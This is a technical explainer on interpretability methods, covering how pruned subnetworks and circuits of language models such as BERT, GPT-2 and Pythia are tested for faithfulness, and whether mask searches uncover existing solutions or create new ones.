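Changing the ablation, the objective, the learning rate or the cut-off can also produce a different subnetwork, but then the two searches differ in problem or method. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues found 12 subnetworks at each sparsity by varying only the random seed.

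## How is a subnetwork checked against the full model?

How well those 12 subnetworks match the BERT model they came from depends on the measure used. The loosest check compares only accuracy. Stricter checks compare individual answers or all the output probabilities. Even a close match doesn't show that the search found special parts, so researchers also test the complement (the rest of the model) and random subnetworks of the same size. The result of each check depends on the ablation method and several smaller choices, some of which can turn a pass into a fail.

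### Accuracy within a tolerance

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar and colleagues count a subnetwork as faithful on a dataset if its accuracy is within 3% of the full model's. Their full BERT scores 83.3% on MNLI, so a subnetwork has to reach about 80.3%, which allows about 290 more wrong answers on the 9,815 development examples. Chance error with that many examples is only about 0.4 points, so the tolerance reflects a decision about how much lost accuracy to ignore rather than an allowance for noise.

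| Model | Full model on MNLI | Sparsity | 12 subnetworks, lowest to highest | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.3% | 50% | – | At most 3 |
| BERT | 83.3% | 70% | 74–76% | 7–9 |
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 50% | 84.1–85.8% | 1.7–3.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 82.0% | 40% | 78.7–80.3% | 1.7–3.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 82.0% | 60% | 74.3–76.9% | 5.1–7.7 |

The 50% BERT subnetworks pass, although they differ widely on HANS. The 70% subnetworks clearly fail, because they are about as accurate as each other but score 7 to 9 points below the full model on familiar data. Calling them "equally accurate" can obscure that gap. Some of their trouble on unfamiliar data may be general damage, which makes them weaker evidence about what the full model contains.

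Bhaskar and colleagues also describe the subnetworks of RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with more pretraining) and the 40% subnetworks of GPT-2 as performing similarly to the full model. The worst of these fall outside the 3-point tolerance by a few tenths of a point. In both cases the average subnetwork is 2.6 points below the full model, so it passes with a 3-point tolerance but would fail with a 2-point one. The tolerance also affects a model's effective size, meaning the size of its smallest faithful subnetwork, because a tighter tolerance can increase this size but not reduce it.

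The test examples also need to be different from those used to find the subnetwork. In the Edge Pruning paper, Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work on circuits tested each method on the same examples it had used to find the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues instead used 200 IOI sentences for the search, 200 for validation and 36,084 for the test. A search that decides which of more than 32,000 edges to keep using only 200 sentences could easily overfit to those sentences.

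### Agreement on single examples

Accuracy counts right answers without recording which ones they are. Suppose a full model gets 830 of 1,000 examples right, and two of its subnetworks, R and S, get 810 right:

| Number of examples | Full model | Subnetwork R | Subnetwork S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | right | right | right |
| 30 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong |
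| 80 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 80 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Subnetworks R and S are both 2 points less accurate than the full model, which is within a 3-point tolerance. But R matches the full model in being right or wrong on 960 examples, and S on only 820. On 220 examples, one of the two subnetworks is right and the other is wrong. Two subnetworks that are each 81% accurate can differ in this way on up to 38% of examples, if they never get the same one wrong.

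Real models can behave as S does. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with copies compressed by storing the weights less precisely, pruning weights or dropping layers. Across six ways of storing the numbers less precisely, accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. When they dropped the last layers of a Llama 2 model one by one, flips rose almost linearly while accuracy barely changed.

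Many flips cancel out because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. This offsets the fact that a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. In one compressed copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU (exam questions with four options) changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 500 right answers out of 1,000 loses 25 of them and changes 66 of its wrong ones. If a third of the 66 land on the right option, the model gains 22. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, although 47 answers have flipped between right and wrong. The other 44 have moved from one wrong option to another, which a count of flips misses. The same can happen on MNLI, which has three labels, and this is a reason to compare the labels themselves and not just whether they are right.

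In the experiment with 100 fine-tunings of BERT, two separate models gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI examples on average. A subnetwork that agrees with its own full model less often than that is a worse copy than another fine-tuned model would be. The 70% subnetworks must fall below this level. The best of them gets 7.3 points fewer right than the full model, so it has to give a different label on at least 7.3% of examples and can agree on at most 92.7%. For the 50% subnetworks, accuracy alone doesn't show whether agreement reaches 93.1%.

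Agreement between circuits should also be compared with the level expected by chance. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, a family of open language models. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, for example by continuing A B C D … A B C with D. Outside the smallest model, two circuits were right or wrong together on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits in the largest model averaged 88% accuracy, so two of them would agree 79% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

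### Agreement on whole distributions

KL divergence also detects changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. On MMLU, it also tracks changed answers, or flips, well. When Dutta and colleagues ranked compressed models by KL divergence and by flips, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.981.

A particular KL divergence is harder to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For one model on one body of text, the share of changed tokens is roughly a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. This is because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL divergence grows with the square of its size. But the constant ranged from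 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. Edge Pruning's best KL divergence on IOI was 0.20. If the same relation held for circuits, which Felicio did not test, anywhere from 6% to 25% of top predictions could have changed.

Much of this spread comes from averaging. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.01 at every token in one text, and in another it is 0.1 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere. Both texts average 0.01. But the average square root is 0.1 for the first and about 0.03 for the second, so we would expect about three times as many changed tokens in the first.

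Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is easier to interpret. In Felicio's data, the share of tokens whose top prediction changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means that about 5% of top predictions changed. KL divergence is still useful for ranking subnetworks of one model on one dataset, which is how Edge Pruning and ACDC were compared, but it is a poor way to compare a circuit for IOI with a circuit for another task.

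### Random subnetworks and the complement

A subnetwork may match the full model just because it keeps so much of the model. Comparing it with random subnetworks of the same size can rule this out. Makou and colleagues drew 100 random sets of edges for each of their circuits, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, however, because they drew each edge separately, and a scattered set of edges may contain few unbroken paths from input to output.

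Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set a higher bar in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by building their random circuits from complete paths. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is good evidence that its particular edges matter.

Some circuits do no better than randomly chosen edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single exam question, using the slope-based method EAP-IG on a Llama model with 386,713 edges. On astronomy questions from MMLU, the circuits beat randomly chosen edges only when they had about 100,000 edges or more. Without this comparison, a circuit of 50,000 edges might have looked like a partial success.

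The complement test runs the model with the subnetwork removed. If the subnetwork contains everything the task needs, the rest of the model should fail. In Makou and colleagues' study, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and the other six complements got one example right out of 225.

If the complement fails, that rules out a second working subnetwork that shares nothing with the circuit, but not one that overlaps with it. In the earlier toy case, edges A and B carry the same information to one component. A circuit might consist of A and the edge from that component to the output. Its complement contains B but not the edge to the output, so it fails, although B and that edge would work together. The Pythia circuits show the same pattern. In the largest model, pairs of circuits found for the same kind of input had an average intersection over union of only 0.385, yet removing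 any one of the circuits left accuracy at or near zero.

### Formal tests of sufficiency and necessity

Shi and colleagues turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence. On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test allows a probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence. Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
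- Minimality. Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that does nothing. To get examples of edges that do nothing, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The others complete a repeated sequence (induction), fill in variable names in Python documentation (docstring), complete a sentence with the name of its indirect object (IOI), and continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than).

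| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled models are a useful control because their correct circuits are known and pass every test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail all of them. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, has little effect on faithfulness.

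A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant difference or dependence, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference or dependence. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit would pass if it did slightly better than the model on half of the examples and much worse on the other half.

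Shi and colleagues add two less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit is sufficient if it is more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits, and partly necessary if removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of them. All four circuits from trained models pass the test for partial necessity when the random circuits are drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit fails it when they are drawn from the whole model.

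For both IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only under interchange ablation, not under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it, particularly under interchange ablation.

### The same circuit under different ablations

The ablation matters just as much when one runs the circuit by itself. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it:

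- Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads outside the circuit. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. This is arguably the better match for their claim, since they had described the circuit as a set of edges, but the typical score then came out well above 100%.
- Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every token position, and not just at positions outside the circuit, also lowered the scores.
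- With mean ablation, the score rose steadily with the number of sentences that went into the mean.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. If Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit in one of those ways, they might have chosen different edges.

Miller and colleagues argue that this is more than measurement error, because the ablation partly defines the task. One compiled model computes what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under interchange ablation, which preserves it. Earlier work had run three search methods with interchange ablation but judged them against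 the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. They made none when compared with the interchange-ablation circuit.

Makou and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale. Under interchange ablation, which they had used to find the circuits, every circuit except those in the smallest model recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Under mean ablation, accuracy was between 14% and 68%. Under zero ablation, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance.

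The wrong ablation can mislead even with a good random control, as an experiment by Yavuz (November 2026) shows. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons that had a large effect on the margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong one's) when zero-ablated.

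| What replaces the 12 neurons' values | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons instead | about 0% |
| Their average on other capital questions | about 0% |
| Their values from another question with the same correct letter | about 0% |
| Their values from another question with the other correct letter | about +1% |

By the usual standards, the first two rows are strong evidence. The neurons' separate effects also added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and the margin fell by 24% when the same neurons were tested on ten new questions. But the model does equally well when the neurons take their values from a question about a different country. Those values are nearly constant, typically around 2.5 in size and varying by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model needs them, like the constant 5 in the earlier ablation example, though Yavuz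 found no sign that they carry information about Paris.

The random control could not have revealed this, because random neurons mostly don't supply a large constant that the answer depends on. Choosing neurons by their effect under zero ablation may even favour neurons that do. Replacing the values with those from other questions is an easy extra test that distinguishes parts that carry information about the question from parts that only keep the network running normally. For the same reason, a head that appears in every zero-ablated subnetwork isn't necessarily doing the task.

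### Averages and single inputs

A circuit can match the full model on average but not on many individual sentences, as the IOI circuit does. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of its single-sentence scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

The extreme values occur because the score divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which is sometimes close to zero. The score therefore depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score for their circuit.

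A widely used variant also subtracts the model's performance on altered inputs:

$$\text{score}=\frac{L(\text{circuit})-L(\text{model on altered input})}{L(\text{model})-L(\text{model on altered input})}$$

$L$ is any measure of performance, such as the logit difference. A circuit that copies the model perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than the model on altered inputs scores 0, but scores can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a Pythia model. On one marketing question from MMLU, Wu and Barez measured $L$ as −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on an altered input and 0.10 for the circuit. This gives a score of about 2.2, which could be mistaken for an excellent result even though the circuit behaves differently from the model.

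Wu and Barez propose a bounded replacement. It divides the distance between circuit and model by the distance between the model's performance on the original and altered inputs, subtracts the result from 1, and sets any negative score to 0. The marketing question scores 0 on this measure. Overshooting the model's performance lowers the score as much as falling short of it, which is appropriate when the goal is to explain the model rather than improve on it.

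### Which connections stay on

A circuit defined by edges can be evaluated at the level of edges or of whole parts. Suppose a search keeps the edge from head A to head B and drops the edges from A to C and D. In an edge-level evaluation, only B receives A's real output. In what Makou and colleagues call a source-level evaluation, any part with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, so C and D receive A's real output too. The model then runs with many connections that the search rejected. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

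Edge-level and source-level evaluation gave different accuracies for the "universal core", the edges that the circuits for all five types of input had in common. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where the core by itself gets about 12% of examples right but appeared to get about 97% right at source level.

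These figures are for the shared core. Complete circuits do well at edge level, so the figures don't mean that published circuits are 85 points worse than reported. They show that a source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look complete. It can also make two circuits with different edges look more alike than they are, since both may run with nearly the same connections. This matters for the later question of whether different circuits do different things, on which Makou and colleagues take a firm view.

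The problem doesn't arise for the BERT subnetworks, whose masks cover whole heads and layers.

### What a study should report

Most of the missing information is cheap to collect, since it requires only further runs of subnetworks that a search has already found. A study that compares several subnetworks of one model should report at least:

- the accuracy of the full model and of every subnetwork on data that the search did not use, with a tolerance chosen in advance;
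- how often each subnetwork gives the same answer as the full model, and how often the subnetworks agree with each other, next to the agreement expected by chance;
- KL divergence or total variation on the same data, including the worst cases as well as the average;
- the ablation, with the data behind any averages or altered inputs, and the main result under at least one other ablation;
- for circuits, the score with only the selected edges switched on;
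- the scores of the complement and of random subnetworks of the same size, built from connected paths if the mask is over edges.

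## Does a mask reveal a solution the model already had, or create one?

A subnetwork can do well on every measure in that list and still work in a way that the full model never did. Like training, a mask search adjusts numbers until a network's outputs are right, but each number ends up as 0 or 1, which removes or keeps one part of the model. A search over enough small parts might therefore assemble them into a new solution.

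"Already had" can also mean either that the full model computes the solution or that the solution determines its answer. Suppose one head raises the right answer's score by 3, another lowers it by 4, and nothing else affects it. The full model gets the answer wrong, but gets it right once a mask removes the second head. The model already had the solution in the first sense, because the first head made the same contribution before masking, but not in the second sense, because the other head outweighed it.

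### Accurate subnetworks in untrained networks

The best evidence for the objection comes from untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave small image classifiers random weights, froze those weights and trained only a mask over them. All the tasks below have ten classes, so random guessing scores 10%.

| Network and dataset | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
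|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 6 convolutional layers, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies all the weights a layer keeps by one number to make up for the weights it has lost. On the digits, a rescaled mask over random weights did as well as ordinary training. The mask results are slightly inflated because they are reported at whichever sparsity did best on the test images.

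The simple rule is to train a copy of the network, keep the weights that ended up large without changing sign, and set the rest to zero. Training was already pushing most of the removed weights towards zero, so the mask moves them the rest of the way. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe masking as a kind of training. In a related experiment, they froze the removed weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the networks usually did worse.

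Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet, a large collection of photos. They kept 30% of the weights in a Wide ResNet-50 network with random weights, and the resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of the photos correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million weights, gets the same score after ordinary training. The subnetwork has about as many weights, 20.6 million.

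Their explanation is a counting argument. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none is good is about $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a trillion and there are 10 trillion subnetworks, this is about 0.005%. The formula treats subnetworks as independent although they share weights, so the argument is only an intuition, but the experiments fit it. Masks worked best when they kept 30–70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Wider networks also gave better subnetworks of the same size.

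Masking random weights also works in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built translation models by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. With pretrained word embeddings, the best of these reached 98% of a trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% on another.

### Masking in place of fine-tuning

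If masks can train a random network, they should be able to teach a pretrained one new tasks. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried this with BERT and two related models on eleven tasks in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They learned a mask over individual weights from labelled examples, without changing the weights themselves, and got results comparable to fine-tuning. A task such as judging the sentiment of a sentence needs a new output layer, and they left that layer's weights random and masked them too.

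The resulting models resemble fine-tuned ones. Moving all the weights in a straight line from the masked model to the fine-tuned model barely changes test accuracy along the way. The search also did worse when it started with only 1% of the weights removed than when it started with 3–10% removed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the mask has to change the model to adapt it to the task, as one would expect of a training method, and that keeping almost all the weights at the start hinders this.

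*Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea for models that answer questions about images. One of these models joins an image encoder to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. It scored 5.7% on a set of image questions before any adaptation, 58.3% after full fine-tuning and 59.5% with a learned mask. This mask was soft, meaning it multiplied each weight by a number between 0 and 1, so the result isn't a subnetwork in the usual sense. But a binary mask that removed only 0.05% of the weights scored 59.1%.

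Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting such a model takes no additional information. The small share of removed weights suggests that most of what the task needs was already in place, but the mask itself contains information, all of it from the training examples. If the mask covers about 360 million weights, as in their widest version, specifying which 0.05% to remove takes about 2 million bits. The model scored 5.7% before masking, so it wasn't using whatever solution the mask may have uncovered.

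### What pruning can extract from a random transformer

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a large enough random transformer contains an approximate copy of any given smaller transformer. Most of the paper is about models trained on bracket languages, in which every bracket must close in the right order, as in "[()]", but this pruning theorem doesn't involve those models.

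A small example shows why such a result is plausible. Suppose the smaller network has a weight of 0.5 between two neurons, and the random network has five routes between the corresponding neurons, with values of 0.94, 0.62, 0.35, −0.27 and −0.81. Keeping 0.94, 0.35 and −0.81 gives a total of 0.48. Keeping 0.94, 0.62, −0.27 and −0.81 also gives 0.48, so two different masks produce the same total. Five routes allow 32 combinations, and each additional route doubles that number, so a modest number of extra routes is enough to get very close to 0.5.

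Let $T$ be the smaller transformer, with $L$ layers and vectors of length $m$. For any error $\epsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a mask over the random transformer's single weights for which

$$\|f_{\text{masked}}(X)-T(X)\|\le \epsilon\,\|X\|$$

on every input $X$ of a given length and of size at most 1. It needs several assumptions:

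- The random transformer has $4L$ layers, with deeper MLPs than the target's. Its vectors are longer than the target's by a factor of order $\log(Lm/\delta)$, and its attention and MLP layers are also wider, by factors that grow with $L$ and with the precision required.
- Its weights are independent random draws from between −1 and 1.
- No weight matrix in the target makes any vector longer.
- Layer normalisation, the rescaling step inside each layer, has a bypass, so that a mask can switch it off.

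In the proof, each pair of layers in the first half of the random transformer imitates one layer of the target. The second half passes the result on almost unchanged.

The target can be any transformer that meets the size conditions. The same random model therefore contains a subnetwork that closes brackets correctly and another that closes them wrongly, and neither is evidence of how the random model itself behaves. Wen and colleagues also show that, for any single weight matrix, one can choose masks for two different targets so that the matrix looks the same in both subnetworks, and someone inspecting only that matrix couldn't tell them apart.

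The theorem shows only that a suitable mask exists, and a search might not find it. It also doesn't cover trained weights, which aren't independent random draws, or masks over whole heads. For a random model with 12 layers, the same number as BERT-base, it covers only targets with at most 3 layers and much shorter vectors. So it doesn't show that masking BERT could produce any desired behaviour. But it does show that when a mask can select from enough individual weights, finding an accurate subnetwork is no evidence that the model had learned the task.

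### How to limit what a mask can create

One reply is to give the search less freedom. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) measures this freedom by the number of bits needed to write down the mask, which is one per entry. For comparison, MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, each with one of three labels, and recording a label takes about 1.6 bits.

| What the mask covers | Bits | MNLI labels that the mask could record |
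|---|---|---|
| 144 heads | 144 | 90 |
| 144 heads and 12 MLP layers | 156 | 98 |
| 36,864 MLP neurons | 36,864 | About 23,000 |
| 100 million weights | 100 million | All of them, 160 times over |

A real search won't use every bit this efficiently, so these are upper limits. Still, 144 bits can't hold much of a solution to MNLI. If a subnetwork of heads gets four in five examples right, nearly all of the work must come from weights that the search didn't change. A mask over 100 million weights has no such limit. (A mask over heads can still expose a contribution that the full model overrules, as in the example of the two heads.)

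Cao and colleagues found that a mask of only 72 bits, one for each weight matrix they masked in BERT, gave high accuracy at labelling parts of speech and at parsing (working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other). But they trained the output layer along with the mask, and that layer, which isn't counted in the 72 bits, could have learned part of the task.

A mask can also be trained to match the model's own outputs instead of the correct labels, which removes the reward for being more accurate than the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, adapted Cao and colleagues' method in this way. It dropped the trained output layer, replaced the loss on labels with a task metric or the KL divergence from the full model, and used interchange ablation instead of zero ablation.

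But when the mask covers single weights, matching outputs isn't enough to show that the model already had the solution. Wen and colleagues' theorem shows that a masked random transformer can copy everything a target does. A close match is better evidence when the mask also has few bits. The search over BERT's 156 parts in *The Heuristic Core* met both conditions.

A more direct check is to run the same search on a model that can't have learned the task. Cao and colleagues reset BERT's layers to random weights, either keeping its pretrained word embeddings or resetting those too, and then searched for subnetworks by masking neurons. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning all the weights from the same starting point as the middle column of results.

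| Task | Pretrained BERT, masked | Layers reset, masked | Everything reset, masked | Layers reset, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 79.1 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 81.8 |

Without the control, the subnetworks for parts of speech and parsing would have looked like equally convincing evidence of what BERT's layers learned. For parts of speech, pretraining the layers added only 6 points. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word embeddings and the trained output layer can label most of them correctly. A subnetwork's 93% score on this task is therefore weak evidence about what the layers learned. For parsing, pretraining the layers added 33 points, which is good evidence that the search used something they learned in pretraining.

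The surviving weights were also in different places. They were spread evenly over the layers in the reset model but concentrated in particular layers in pretrained BERT. The layers for parts of speech were lowest, followed by those for parsing and then those for names. Earlier work had found the same order using other methods.

Removing the subnetwork can also test whether the full model depends on it. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained models on tasks that combine two rules. In one task, the model sees four pictures of two shapes and has to pick the one that breaks a combined rule: the shapes must touch, and one must be inside the other. They then used labels to train a mask over single weights to apply only the "inside" rule, which gave the search plenty of freedom to create something new. Finally, they removed the resulting subnetwork from the full model. If the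 full model used those weights for the "inside" rule, it should now fail on that rule but still cope with "touching". Many of the models showed this pattern, though most didn't separate the two rules perfectly. The pattern would be unlikely if the search had assembled the solution from unrelated weights.

### Subnetworks that work only after training

Studies that retrain a subnetwork's weights before testing it answer a different question. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on a task, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their pretrained values and repeated the process. Reaching 70% sparsity takes about 12 rounds. They then fine-tuned the subnetwork on the task and compared it with a fine-tuned full model.

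| What they fine-tuned | MNLI, 70% sparsity | QQP, 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| The subnetwork they found | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| A random subnetwork of the same size | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| The same mask over random weights | 61.0% | 77.0% |
| The same mask over shuffled pretrained weights | 70.1% | 79.2% |

Both the mask and the pretrained weights matter. But before the final fine-tuning, the subnetwork has only pretrained weights and an untrained output layer, so it can't do MNLI. The result shows that this part of BERT is a good starting point for training, but not that it already contained a solution to MNLI.

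With larger units, even the choice of mask matters less. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) describes pruning whole heads and MLP layers and then fine-tuning again. On most tasks, random masks did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, although their results varied much more between random seeds. Masking a few large units, as advised earlier, therefore restricts the search only if the weights stay frozen, because fine-tuning restores all the freedom the mask removed.

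Many trainable subnetworks are also easy to find. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) reports several in a single network with fixed initial weights, and they overlapped only about as much as expected by chance.

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to maths or sorting problems and training makes correct answers more likely. In each run, they let only a random 1% of the weights change. All 20 random choices gave results comparable to training every weight, and nearly all matched or beat it. The average intersection over union between two choices was 0.005, as expected by chance, since two random 1% samples share 0.01% of the weights and together cover 1.99%. They conclude that pretrained models contain many "viable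 sparse subnetworks".

In these runs, however, the mask only decided which 1% of the weights could change. The other 99% stayed fixed but were still used, so the 1% aren't a subnetwork in the usual sense.

All 20 choices could have succeeded without the model already containing 20 solutions. Suppose a model's answer depends on the sum of 100 weights, and the sum is 1 too low. Training can correct it by raising every weight by 0.01 or any single weight by 1. Training any one weight alone would therefore succeed, even though no weight held the solution beforehand. Adewuyi and colleagues give a similar explanation. They estimate that on one task the updates that affect the model's behaviour lie in only about 44 directions, and a large random sample of weights can produce a change in any of them. Consistent with this, they used a learning rate 100 times higher when training 1% of the weights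 than when training all of them. Performance held up when they trained as few as 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

### The claim of personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, say that language models already contain separate subnetworks for different personalities. For each personality, they ran a small set of matching texts through Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the average activity of its input. They then kept each neuron's highest-scoring weights, often removing 60% of the weights overall. In the best setting, 75% of the masks shifted the model to the intended type on a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types.

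These masks have billions of entries, so a mask could in principle encode a lot of information. The method uses much less of this capacity than learning a mask would, because it applies a fixed formula to 128 short texts and never adjusts the mask to improve the result. This supports Ye and colleagues' interpretation.

The masks here are meant to change the full model's outputs, so they can't also match them. Unmasked Llama-3-8B scores as ENFJ, and the INFP mask makes it answer differently. At most, the mask could reveal a personality that the model can adopt but doesn't show by default.

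Ye and colleagues report no control with random masks or randomised weights, and they used a single random seed. Randomising the weights would help little, because a random language model can't answer a questionnaire. Random masks of the same sparsity, or masks based on neutral text, would be more informative, since removing 60% of a model's weights could change its answers whatever the texts were about. The results do contain a partial control. On the scale from extraversion to introversion, the unmasked model scored −2, the INFP mask +9 and the ENFJ mask −3, so the choice of texts clearly matters. But the masks for opposite traits differed in only about 1% of their entries on average, so they look more like small variations on one pruned model than like separate subnetworks.

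The results for power-seeking are weaker. Ye and colleagues asked the models to choose between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Their masks scored between 51.5% and 60.5%. The largest gain they report for Llama-2-13B is 15.5 points, but the prompt it is measured against scored 41.0%, which is worse than guessing, and the mask scored 56.5%. All the scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be if the test had 200 questions. In that case, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and most of the scores for Llama-2-13B would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

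Ye and colleagues also tried to show that the subnetworks are real pathways inside the model. They applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B and then restored the removed weights in one layer at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little, but restoring part of one early MLP layer moved the score for perceiving against judging from 15–4 to 6–13, back towards the unmasked model's type. This shows where the mask has its effect, but not that the full model already had an INFP pathway, because undoing part of the mask would weaken the new personality even if the mask had created it.

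## How do equally accurate subnetworks of one model differ on unfamiliar data?

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT on MNLI and another on QQP, froze both, and ran the mask search with 12 random seeds at each of two sparsities. The search could have removed MLP layers but never did, so the subnetworks of each BERT differ only in which attention heads they keep.

They tested the MNLI subnetworks mainly on the four HANS subcases where the full BERT does best: subject-object swaps, prepositional phrases, clauses under "if" and clauses under a verb. For the QQP subnetworks they used the 8,696 PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases. The word-overlap shortcut or one of its variants gives the wrong answer on each of these examples, so a model that always followed the shortcuts would score 0%.

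### Twelve subnetworks of one BERT

At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks came within 3 points of the full model on MNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on examples with clauses under "if", such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept". This 46-point spread among 12 masks over one set of weights is nearly as wide as the 56-point spread across the hundred separately fine-tuned BERTs.

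Which subnetwork does better also depends on the subcase:

| | Full BERT | Subnetwork 5 | Subnetwork 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 86.7% | 19.5% | 41.4% |
| Clause under "if" | 33.0% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

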